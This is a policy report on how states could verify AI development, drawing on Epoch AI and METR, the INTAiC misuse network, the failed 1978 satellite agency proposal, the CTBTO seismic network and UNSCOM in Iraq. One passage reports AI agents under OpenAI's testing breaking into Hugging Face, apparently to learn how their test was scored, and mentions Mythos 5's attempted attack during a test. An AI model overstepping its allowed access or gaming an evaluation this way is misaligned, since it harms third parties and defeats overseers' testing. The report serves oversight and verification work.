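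Satellite images do not show improvements in algorithms either. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its data centre looks the same from above. The images also cannot show how capable an unreleased model is.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the access needed to answer such questions. It used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

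A middle power can count Horinger's cooling towers for itself, but it has to take much of METR's finding on trust, even though that finding is more informative about how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would be useful to rivals. Governments could ask for a second evaluator with the same access to check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence.

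### INTAiC and the evidence on misuse

INTAiC also deals with information that companies hold, but this information is about attacks rather than research. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that governments have focused mostly on testing models' capabilities before release and have done much less to record how attackers use them. INTAiC's first workstream, which the forum leads with the General Purpose AI Policy Lab, is meant to fill this gap.

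No single organisation has all the information. A developer can see what someone asks its model, but often not what the person does with the answer. A security company investigating a break-in sees what the attacker did, but often doesn't know what they asked a model. Developers are also losing sight of some attackers, who are moving to open-weight models or buying access from resellers that use fraudulent accounts.

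The white paper cites industry data showing that AI-enabled operations by hostile groups rose by about 89% in 2025. That figure does not show how much AI helped the attackers, which the forum considers the more important question. It may also leave out much of this activity in countries where few organisations can pay for professional security monitoring.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, contributed to the paper and described the same difficulty in criminal cases. AI may be only one part of a fraud, so police forces cannot easily compare its effects across countries. INTERPOL wants common terms, structured reporting and trusted channels for sharing information, while protecting personal data and ongoing investigations.

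The contributors include Microsoft, Google's threat intelligence group, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The Paris Peace Forum also lists research groups and representatives of the French foreign ministry. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* reports a more ambitious aim of creating an international coalition that could respond quickly to AI-related threats. Members would need to share warnings within hours, which is much harder than writing a joint report.

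### Who pays for independent research

The second workstream covers research that tries to anticipate misuse. The Paris Peace Forum and the French non-profit CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries for the forum's report *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). They found that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, philanthropists give about $1 to research on AI safety and security. Almost none of that philanthropic money goes to work that combines AI and cybersecurity.

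The ratio is rough, and the paper's own figures imply a wider gap. They put philanthropic funding at around $200 million a year and investment in AI capabilities at hundreds of billions, but 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. The ratio also leaves out public money, such as the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would narrow the gap.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from a few donors in the United States and Britain. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. The fund disappeared when FTX collapsed in 2022, and no other donor was ready to replace it. The AI Safety Fund, which had initial commitments of more than $10 million in 2023, is one of the few funds that support both AI safety and cybersecurity research. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose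 products such research would examine.

Public funding does not fill the gap. Japan's AI safety institute tests models but commissions no outside research, and the American security programme that includes Gold Eagle commissions none either. Philanthropists can also be slow. One American funder said that researchers would be paid five months after a call for proposals at best. At the pace the British institute estimated in early 2026, AI's cyber capabilities could double in that time.

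Lack of money can also distort results. Models tend to perform better when evaluators can spend more on computing power, so a poorly funded evaluator will underestimate what a model can do. A respondent at an international organisation in France said that most tests and datasets reflect rich countries and the English language, so they understate risks elsewhere.

INTAiC planned to present its first results at the Paris Peace Forum's annual conference on 10 and 11 November 2026. It promised an index of AI-related cyber threats, a report mapping misuse, a series of briefings for governments and a list of research priorities agreed between researchers and funders. It is unclear how much of this it delivered.

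### When other governments hear about an incident

INTAiC's first workstream covers patterns over time, whereas a government facing an attack needs to hear about individual incidents quickly. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects news reports of AI incidents in a public database, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting them. Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, developers can voluntarily publish accounts of how they manage risks. Neither arrangement obliges a developer to warn a foreign government. EU law requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but governments outside the EU have no right to those reports.

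The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what such governments can learn from public sources. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into the platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour, published in August, found that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

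Any government could read an independent account within weeks and tighten its own tests. That was probably soon enough for writing new rules, but too late for responding to the incident. A ministry whose researchers kept models on Hugging Face would have wanted to know at once whether anyone had tampered with them.

A shared reporting system could also have connected this incident with Mythos 5's attempted attack during a British test the same month. An office that received prompt reports of both could have warned testing laboratories to check that their agents could not reach the outside world. It could have done so without explaining how either attack worked, and keeping those details out of warnings should make companies more willing to report.

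Governments appear to want something of this kind. President Emmanuel Macron said that heads of government, leaders of AI companies and other participants in talks in Paris in early November had agreed on the need to share alerts better after serious incidents. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports no deadline or common threshold for sending an alert. Without a common threshold, a company can decide for itself what counts as serious and keep quiet about an embarrassing incident.

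### Whether poorer states can rely on these groups

Epoch AI's data-centre estimates are useful to a poor state because they are free and come with calculations that officials can check. A finance ministry negotiating with a cloud company could use them to judge the real size of a proposed data centre. But Epoch AI decides which sites to cover, and most are in the United States, although it includes smaller sites elsewhere to make the database more balanced.

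INTAiC has promised to include countries that existing arrangements neglect. So far the named contributors are mostly European and American organisations, apart from INTERPOL, which has members around the world. In its findings on Africa, INTERPOL stresses online scams and sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images. A network led by companies that protect large businesses might pay more attention to ransomware and corporate espionage. African police forces and emergency response teams would need a say in what the index measures, and money for the staff who collect the data.

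Corporate membership creates a conflict of interest. Microsoft and Google sell both AI and protection against attacks, so they could have reasons to play down misuse of their own models or to exaggerate the general threat. Excluding them would be worse, because their records contain some of the best evidence. INTAiC could let companies comment without controlling the text, as the *International AI Safety Report* does. It could also state which company supplied which figures.

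Money from several governments would make the network less dependent on private donors. The Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports non-profit cybersecurity groups, is funded by a philanthropist and five foreign ministries. It expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. All five ministries belong to rich countries, so a similar fund for AI monitoring would need to include seats for the states it was supposed to help.

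No one is formally answerable to foreign governments for either group's mistakes. If Epoch AI overestimated the size of a country's data centre and a neighbouring state restricted chip sales in response, the country could complain, but it could not demand an inquiry or have anyone removed. Epoch AI publishes its calculations, so the country could use them to prove the error. The Five Eyes agencies offered no such opportunity with their June warning.

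INTAiC's index will be harder to check if it relies on confidential records from companies and police forces. A small review panel, with members from countries that contribute no data, could inspect those records and publish corrections. Governments that use the index could fund it only if it has such a panel.

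## The satellite agency France proposed in 1978

Epoch AI can today buy satellite images sharp enough to show the fans on a data centre's roof. In the 1970s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph almost any place when they chose. They used the images to check each other's compliance with arms-control agreements and rarely shared them. In May 1978, at a UN special session on disarmament, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed giving other countries the same ability through an International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA). Most governments that responded liked the idea, but nobody built the agency.

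### The design

The French Government (1978) set out its plan in a memorandum to the session. ISMA would be a specialised agency of the UN, open to every UN member. A body of all its members and a smaller, regionally balanced council would run it. Its own technicians would analyse the images. Compulsory and voluntary contributions would fund it, along with fees from states that used its services.

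The agency would help verify arms-control treaties and investigate crises. It could help verify an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, while a new treaty could give it a role from the start. A state could ask for a crisis investigation if it had good reason to think that another state was breaking an agreement with it or endangering its security.

The agency would have needed a suspected state's consent before investigating it, so a state with something to hide could have refused. This rule was stricter than the superpowers' own practice, since they photographed each other without asking. The UN Security Council could also have called for an investigation, but the United States and the Soviet Union could each have vetoed it.

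France wanted the agency to grow in three stages because satellites were so expensive. The table combines France's plan with cost estimates that UN experts made later, as reported in *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987).

| Stage | What the agency would have | Who would take the pictures | Estimated cost in 1980 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to process and interpret images | States with satellites | About $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images |
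| 2 | Ground stations that receive data directly from satellites | States with satellites | $60–80 million to build ten stations |
| 3 | Its own satellites | The agency | About $1 billion for three satellites |

ISMA would therefore have begun by pooling data from satellite owners and started collecting its own only in the third stage. Until then, it would have had only the data those owners chose to share.

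### What the UN experts found

On 14 December 1978, the General Assembly voted by 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to ask governments for their views and to commission a study. The United States and the Soviet bloc abstained. The vote did not commit anyone to creating the agency.

An adviser at the French space agency chaired the group of experts. The other 12 members came from countries such as India, Egypt, Sweden and Yugoslavia, and none came from either superpower. Their preliminary conclusions appeared in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979). They wanted images with a resolution of 3 to 5 metres to detect large weapons and military facilities, and about 0.5 metres to describe most types of weapon. Only a few national military systems could provide the finer images. The experts expected civilian satellites to improve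 and more countries to launch them.

Satellites suit some treaties much better than others. They could not check the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, and could only supplement inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a legal thesis, *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, Ushioda (1992) judged satellite monitoring technically feasible for 7 of 15 multilateral agreements, including drafts, and for all six of the US–Soviet agreements examined. The agency's images would thus have best suited treaties between the US and the Soviet Union, which already had satellites. Other countries would still have gained, since they had no independent way to tell whether the superpowers were keeping their promises.

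According to Ushioda, the experts' final report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), found nothing in international law to prevent an intergovernmental agency from monitoring by satellite. A harder legal problem was that many treaties gave an outside agency no role, and amending them could take years. Amending the Antarctic Treaty, for instance, required unanimous agreement among its leading parties. The experts suggested that members could avoid many of these amendments by using ISMA as if it were their own national technical means.

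The experts put the annual cost of even the third stage at well under 1% of the world's military spending. One satellite able to change its orbit and take close-up images would have cost about $1.5 billion over ten years, including research and ground facilities. A writer whom Dorn quotes put world military spending at more than $1.6 trillion between the special sessions of 1978 and 1982. By those figures, the satellite's annual cost would have been about 0.04% of annual military spending. The US government objected in 1979 that the agency might cost as much as the entire UN budget. Both comparisons could be right, because the UN's budget was a tiny fraction of the world's military spending.

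### Who could see images of whose territory

In *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*, Dupuy (1984) expected most countries to join the agency in the hope of learning about their neighbours. The same countries might then object to anyone sharing images of their own territory.

Under the plan Dupuy examined, the agency would keep the raw images and issue factual reports in plain language. A report might describe troop movements or confirm that a demilitarised zone was empty. The agency would withhold the images because most members lacked the skill to interpret them, and releasing them would favour the few that had it. But members would then have to trust the agency's analysts. The plan left open whether reports should go to every member or only to the states in a dispute and the Security Council.

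The governments that replied to the UN also disagreed about this. Their letters are in another report with the same title, the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Romania wanted the agency to publish its results for all states and the general public. Yet a year earlier, Romania had joined the Soviet Union and seven other states in a convention that required a country's consent before anyone passed on satellite data about its natural resources. Spain wanted safeguards to stop members from using the data to threaten another country. Yugoslavia wanted equal access to all the information, but also wanted the agency's work to be acceptable to the countries it observed.

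The experts proposed obtaining members' consent in advance. Ushioda explains that they wanted the founding treaty to let the agency observe any member's territory during a crisis. A suspected member could refuse under the French plan, but not under this treaty. The agency would still need a separate agreement to monitor a country that had not joined.

### The objections

Of the 38 governments that replied, only the United States and Cuba opposed the agency. The American government called it "neither feasible nor desirable" for the foreseeable future and doubted that members could agree on where to point the satellites or what the images showed. Requiring consensus for every decision would soon paralyse the agency, but many states would not accept majority votes on national security. Public disputes over whether a state had broken a treaty could also weaken confidence in arms control.

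The United States also raised practical objections. Many members would not be parties to the treaty being monitored, so giving every member all the data would be risky, but restrictions would probably be impossible to enforce. Analysts often need other intelligence to interpret an image, and the agency would not have it. Without satellites of its own, the agency would depend on raw data that states had selected. States would be reluctant to share data that revealed what their satellites could see, because this could help others evade detection.

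This last objection was the strongest, because the first two stages depended on other states' data. The third stage would have avoided that problem, but the agency would still have had to interpret its images without secret intelligence. Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, later gave a simpler reason for the American position: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather". According to Dorn, by 1985 Turner thought the position had been mistaken and that the United States could safely share much of its older satellite technology.

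The Soviet Union did not reply in 1979. It abstained again that year, when the General Assembly asked for the full study, and voted against the proposal in December 1982. The 1982 resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with the United States among the 11 abstentions. According to Dorn, the Soviet delegation argued that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament, and that its legal status was still unclear. Cuba had made a similar argument about disarmament in 1979 and warned against interference in states' internal affairs.

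The Soviet argument had some substance. An image that verifies a missile treaty can also help an enemy choose targets, and with no treaty in force the images would have less benefit to offset that danger. But the Soviet Union already took such images of other countries, so the argument did not justify leaving everyone else without them.

Many non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither superpower's bloc, supported ISMA. India said it would join, and Egypt wanted the agency to apply the same methods to every country. At a 1986 summit in Harare, nearly a hundred non-aligned states went further and asked the UN Secretary-General and the Conference on Disarmament to look for ways to bring military satellites under international control. Austria, which was neutral, made the case for outsiders most clearly. In its 1979 reply, it argued that nuclear weapons threatened every country, yet only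 the states with the largest arsenals could check how many the others had.

### Why nobody built it

The supporters had enough votes but lacked the satellites the agency needed. Japan had warned in 1979 that the agency needed the agreement of the states that could launch them. Without American or Soviet images, the agency would have had little to interpret in its first stage. Supporters could have gone straight to the third stage, but they would have needed to find about $1 billion and agree on who would control the satellites.

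In 1983, the UN Secretary-General reported that the General Assembly would have to choose a process and a legal framework for creating the agency. No government took that step. Meanwhile, France was developing a civilian satellite called SPOT with Sweden and Belgium.

The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1988 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia proposed an international space monitoring agency based on the French idea. The Soviet government also offered to consider launching the agency's satellites on its own rockets. In 1987, Dorn had seen no sign of a similar change in Washington. After the Cold War, *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (Hashimoto, 1994) called for a revived ISMA that would use civilian as well as military satellites to help settle regional disputes. That proposal did not produce an agency either.

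### The EU Satellite Centre and the market for images

Western Europe built something close to ISMA's first stage for itself. In 1991 the Western European Union, a defence alliance, decided to set up a satellite centre at Torrejón, near Madrid. The EU took it over in 2002, and it is now the EU Satellite Centre. Its analysts interpret images from commercial companies and from satellites that some member states own, and the centre has no satellites itself. This gives small EU countries access to skills they might not be able to afford. But the centre works mainly for the EU and its members, and a government in Africa or Asia has no general right to its reports.

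Commercial images reached many more countries. In 1986, SPOT began selling images with a resolution of 10 metres (Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, 1986). These were too coarse for the work the UN experts had in mind. In 1999, an American company launched a satellite with a resolution of about 1 metre, and the best commercial images now show details of 30 centimetres or less. A ministry or a research group can therefore buy sharper images than the experts wanted for identifying weapons.

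The commercial market ended the superpowers' monopoly on detailed images, as France had wanted, but this took more than 20 years. Buyers can still lose access, as Ukraine found in 2025, and the market does not give them a shared assessment. Two governments in a border dispute can buy the same image and disagree about what it shows. ISMA could have given both a report from analysts who worked for neither government.

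Countries that worried about images of their own land may have ended up worse off without ISMA. A rival can now buy pictures of their military bases without their permission and often without their knowledge. As members, they would at least have had a say in who received such images.

### Lessons for an AI body

The General Assembly appointed its AI panel over American opposition in February 2026, but the panel needed only scientists and published research. A UN body that tested restricted models would be in ISMA's position, because the Assembly cannot make an American company or the US government hand over a model by majority vote.

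Money would help an AI body less than it would have helped ISMA. A satellite can photograph a missile base without the base owner's permission, but an AI body would have no comparable way to observe an unreleased model. Even if it trained its own frontier model, it would learn about other developers' models only indirectly.

Open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely, are the closest equivalent to commercial images. Testing them can give a rough idea of what restricted models can do, but only after a delay. A late picture of a large missile base can still be useful because the base may stay in the same place for decades, but a warning about an AI model's hacking skills loses much of its value if it arrives after criminals have a similar model.

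An AI body could still begin with material it could get without any great power's consent, such as open-weight models, commercial satellite images and trade records. In 1986 Dorn suggested a similar start for ISMA, with a small centre to interpret the images SPOT was about to sell. Such a body would learn little about the newest restricted models at first. But its staff would gain experience and be ready to use better information if a dominant state changed its mind, as the Soviet Union did in 1988.

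## The nuclear test-ban organisation's monitoring network

France's satellite agency failed because the states with satellites would not support it. In the 1990s, governments agreed to build a shared network of sensors for the narrower job of detecting nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has never come into force, but a preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the network. The commission is known by the name of the body it is preparing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). It offers the same data to all 187 states that have signed the treaty, which makes it the clearest case of a body that collects its own information and shares it equally.

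### Four kinds of sensor

The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations had been certified by the end of 2025.

| Sensor | What it detects | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves that an explosion sends through the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves that travel through the ocean | 11 | 11 |
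| Infrasound | Sound waves in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations show when and where something exploded, but a large chemical explosion can produce similar signals. Radioactive gases such as xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear. But they may take weeks to leak out of the ground, or never escape, and analysts have to distinguish them from the radioactive xenon that is always in the atmosphere.

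The network has 50 primary seismic stations, including one at Torodi in Niger, which send data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Another 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. When stations detect a tremor, software at the centre compares the times at which the waves reached them and calculates where and when the waves began. Analysts check and correct the results, then issue them in a bulletin. The centre makes the raw data and the analysis available to member states, most of which receive them through a national data centre, such as Jamaica's earthquake research unit at the University of the West Indies.

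Host states own and operate the stations, although the CTBTO has authority over the network. A government could therefore switch off the stations on its own territory, but it could not stop the waves from an explosion from reaching stations in other countries.

### The North Korean test of September 2017

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test on 3 September 2017. More than 100 of the network's facilities detected it, according to the CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests*. The CTBTO first put the magnitude at 5.8 and later at 6.07.

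The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that analysts narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres, the size of a circle about 12 kilometres across. For North Korea's first test, in 2006, the area was 880 square kilometres, because the explosion was smaller and the network had fewer stations. The treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so even the 2006 estimate was precise enough to direct an inspection.

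Member states received the data in near real time. CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives a fuller timetable for the previous test. The first automatic detection used 25 seismic stations and put the magnitude at 5.0. States could see the data immediately and the automatic analysis shortly afterwards. Eight hours after the explosion, CTBTO staff briefed them in Vienna. Analysts later used data from more than 100 stations to revise the magnitude to 5.1. In 2013, states had data on a test before North Korea announced it. Unlike intercepts that the United States passes to an ally, such data does not need a disclosure officer's approval before release.

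National agencies added their own estimates in 2017. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) reports that the US Geological Survey (USGS) first gave a magnitude of 5.2 and quickly raised it to 6.3. The scale is logarithmic, so the measured waves are roughly three times as large at 6.3 as at 5.8. USGS's *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017) also gives a location, with an uncertainty of 1.4 kilometres.

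In *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), NORSAR, the research foundation that serves as Norway's national data centre, estimated the explosive power at 120 kilotons, eight times its figure for the Hiroshima bomb. It based this on a magnitude of 5.8, and a higher magnitude would imply a larger bomb. North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb. NORSAR said seismic data alone could not settle this, though a larger explosion made the claim more credible.

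Norway has no nuclear weapons, yet it could publish its own estimate without relying on an American one. South Korea had no similar way to check the American report that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya.

The network can miss very small tests. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90% confident of evading the seismic network. A test that small, less than 1% of the Hiroshima bomb, would be of little use for developing a new warhead, but it could help a state confirm that an old design still works.

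### Who decides whether a state broke the treaty

Member states and their national data centres, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Chalmers and Wingo contrast this with nuclear safeguards, where IAEA inspectors must report violations to their director general.

This arrangement protects the staff from pressure to reach a verdict, and no government has to accept a conclusion that it cannot check. But a government without seismologists may adopt an ally's conclusion. The treaty lets such governments ask the data centre to analyse a particular event, free of charge within reason. The result counts as the requesting state's own work, but all members can see it.

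The data centre's staff do make some judgements. They screen out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, using criteria that member states are to approve. States can still examine the raw data if they think the staff have dismissed something important.

Once the treaty is in force, a suspicious state will be able to demand that another state explain itself within 48 hours. It will also be able to request an on-site inspection, which needs at least 30 votes in the 51-member executive council. No country has a veto, but 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The council can also penalise a state for an abusive request, for example by making it pay the costs.

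### The dispute over secret evidence

Some states can add evidence from their own satellites and other national technical means. The negotiators argued over whether such evidence could justify an inspection. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* describes how China and Pakistan tried to exclude it. Only a few states had these means, and they could choose what to reveal. Pakistan's foreign minister warned of information that could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". Several non-aligned countries also feared that the treaty would make espionage legitimate.

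China wanted the shared network to have its own satellites. Like the French plan of 1978, the proposal would have given every member access to information that only a few could collect alone. Most states did not want to pay for the satellites.

The United States and Russia wanted states to be allowed to use evidence they had gathered themselves. They argued that a state planning to cheat could work out what the shared network would miss, but could not be sure what other states' sensors would detect. The US government also needed the Senate's approval for the treaty. According to talk in Washington, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would not certify that the treaty was verifiable unless they could use their own evidence. American negotiators called the issue a "treaty breaker".

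France suggested allowing both the network's data and technical information that states collect by their own means, but giving them different weight. The United States rejected this. Under the final text, a state may base its request on either or both, but it must have obtained its own information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", including respect for other states' sovereignty.

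The article does not name espionage, but Russia understood the reference to international law to exclude it. The word "technical" also makes it hard to base a request on a spy's report alone. It is less clear whether a request could rely on intercepted communications, because a state collects them by technical means but the target would call this spying.

China accepted the wording and concentrated on making inspections harder to approve. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected, but later said it could accept a requirement for majority approval, or 26 votes. China refused to sign on those terms, and the two governments settled on 30 votes. Even after the treaty was adopted, China's ambassador complained that it gave national evidence the same status as the network's data, according to the Indian research centre CAPSS (2026).

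China's complaint is strongest for very small explosions, which the shared network may miss. A state accused of one could face evidence that most of the council could not check. For larger explosions, members can compare any national claim with data they all hold.

### Equal rights and unequal use

By August 2025, about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to the network's data. The other 34 signatories had no access, and some states with access made little use of the data. To use it, a government needs a secure account, suitable computers and people who can read a seismic trace or a radiation spectrum.

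In 2022 the CTBTO launched a programme to close this gap. According to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, staff help governments open accounts, set up national data centres and train analysts. The programme also supplies equipment to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money.

By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived data centres, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres that year, so poor countries were not the only ones that had lacked them. These figures do not show how many of the new centres could analyse a suspicious event on their own. The CTBTO is still studying how the centres use the data.

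The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025, including 103 in the data centre's division. Its budget was $139.3 million, and member states froze it at that level for 2026. They share the cost according to the scale used for the UN budget, under which richer countries pay more. By the end of 2025, only 104 states had paid that year's contributions in full, and the CTBTO had collected about 84% of what members owed for the year. A year earlier, it had collected about 95% of the dollar portion and 93% of the euro portion.

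Money also affects which sensors work. Host countries must pay to maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries struggle to do so. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay.

The data centre is building a new analysis system on software donated by the United States. This saves money but makes the centre more dependent on its largest contributor. Experts from 25 national data centres tested part of the software themselves, which gives some protection against errors or hidden features.

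### Thirty years without a treaty in force

The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Any one of the nine can block it from taking effect, a much stronger power than any state would have over an inspection.

The CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. It has practised them in Kazakhstan and Jordan, and Namibia agreed to host a third large exercise in 2026. The network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. It also provides data for tsunami warnings, under agreements with 22 states, and for scientific research. These uses give governments a reason to maintain their stations when nobody is testing nuclear weapons.

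VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, notes that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have all observed voluntary moratoriums on testing since the 1990s. It is hard to say how much the network contributed to this restraint, but it does make a large test very unlikely to go undetected.

China and the United States both host monitoring stations, even though neither has ratified the test-ban treaty. Taking part exposes few of their secrets, because a seismometer in Lanzhou reveals almost nothing about Chinese weapons laboratories. An AI body could likewise start collecting data before governments agree on limits.

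### What could serve as a seismometer for AI

An AI body would need sensors that show when a developer is training a very powerful model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a US government AI project work with other countries on common standards and develop ways to verify future international agreements. The verification methods could include controls built into AI chips.

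A simpler option is a register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The register would show which countries and companies could carry out a large training run, but not whether they were doing so. It would also miss smuggled chips. Data on electricity use could show that a registered site was busy, but neither these data nor Epoch AI's satellite images would reliably distinguish training from other work.

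Monitoring hardware inside data centres could record how much computation each job used and how the chips exchanged data. Digital signatures could reveal whether someone had altered these records on their way to an international data centre, and the CTBTO already authenticates its stations' data. But the records could not reveal work on chips that had no monitoring device.

The comparison between detecting AI training and detecting nuclear tests with a seismometer is weak because an explosion sends out waves that no government can stop at its border. The CTBTO could locate North Korea's tests without the country's consent or a sensor on its territory. A training run gives off heat but no comparable signal, so inspectors would need access to the building or the chips, and a state that wanted to cheat could refuse. It could also split a run among several smaller sites, whereas a state that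 wants to hide a nuclear test generally has to make the explosion smaller.

An AI body would also find it harder to give all its members equal access. The CTBTO can give its data to every signatory because the data contain few secrets. Records from inside a data centre could expose customers' work or a developer's training methods, so host states would want to restrict access to those records. Members who received only a summary could not repeat the analysis, as NORSAR can with seismic data.

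Like a nuclear explosion, an AI system's attack on a foreign network leaves traces abroad, whatever its own government wants. States could place decoy servers in many countries and send records of attacks on them to every member state, without needing permission from the country where the model was trained. The decoys would detect only systems already carrying out attacks, and analysts would often struggle to tell how much of an attack was the work of AI.

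## Inspectors who depend on states' intelligence: Iraq and the IAEA

The test-ban organisation detects explosions with its own sensors, but inspectors looking for a hidden laboratory usually need information about where to look, which often comes from a national intelligence service with its own reasons for helping. Such services worked with UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s and later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) evidence about Iran. Iraq and Iran both accused the inspectors of working for their enemies, and Iraq's accusation turned out to be partly true.

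### Why agencies and inspectors need each other

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, described national intelligence agencies and international inspectors as complementary. Agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret activity. They can recruit an engineer or intercept a phone call without the suspected country's permission. Inspectors cannot do that, but governments see them as legitimate, so they can enter a site, check what its owner has declared, and confirm or disprove an accusation.

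Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors then measure it and monitor the sites that hold it. A state that plans to cheat can leave a site undeclared. To find such sites, the IAEA analyses its own limited information and accepts voluntary tips from national agencies. It can follow up a tip much more easily in countries that have accepted an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol.

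Before the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system. Even afterwards, Iran secretly built uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom, and declared them only after the IAEA had learned about them from others.

The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that inspectors in Iraq had always depended on leads such as a defector's account or a satellite photograph, and were running short of both leads and time.

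Acton thinks that intelligence agencies endanger their sources when they share intelligence with inspectors, who may lose their reputation for impartiality or act on a forgery. He still considers sharing critical to verification and believes that governments and inspectors can make it less controversial.

### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear programme. A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim later found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and overseen or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995.

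UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence, equipment and many of its staff. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) called it the first international intelligence service and perhaps the last. Divided loyalty became a problem almost immediately. In 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat in charge, stopped this.

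Two eavesdropping operations followed. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first, in which inspectors carried commercial radio scanners to record the Iraqi security forces that were hiding weapons from them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation. The operation served UNSCOM's purpose, but it also gave the three governments a chance to learn things unrelated to banned weapons.

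*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the second operation. Starting in 1993, UNSCOM installed video cameras at Iraqi sites, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid extra antennas inside.

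The antennas intercepted microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking them up. The intercepts helped American military planners but were mostly irrelevant to UNSCOM. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

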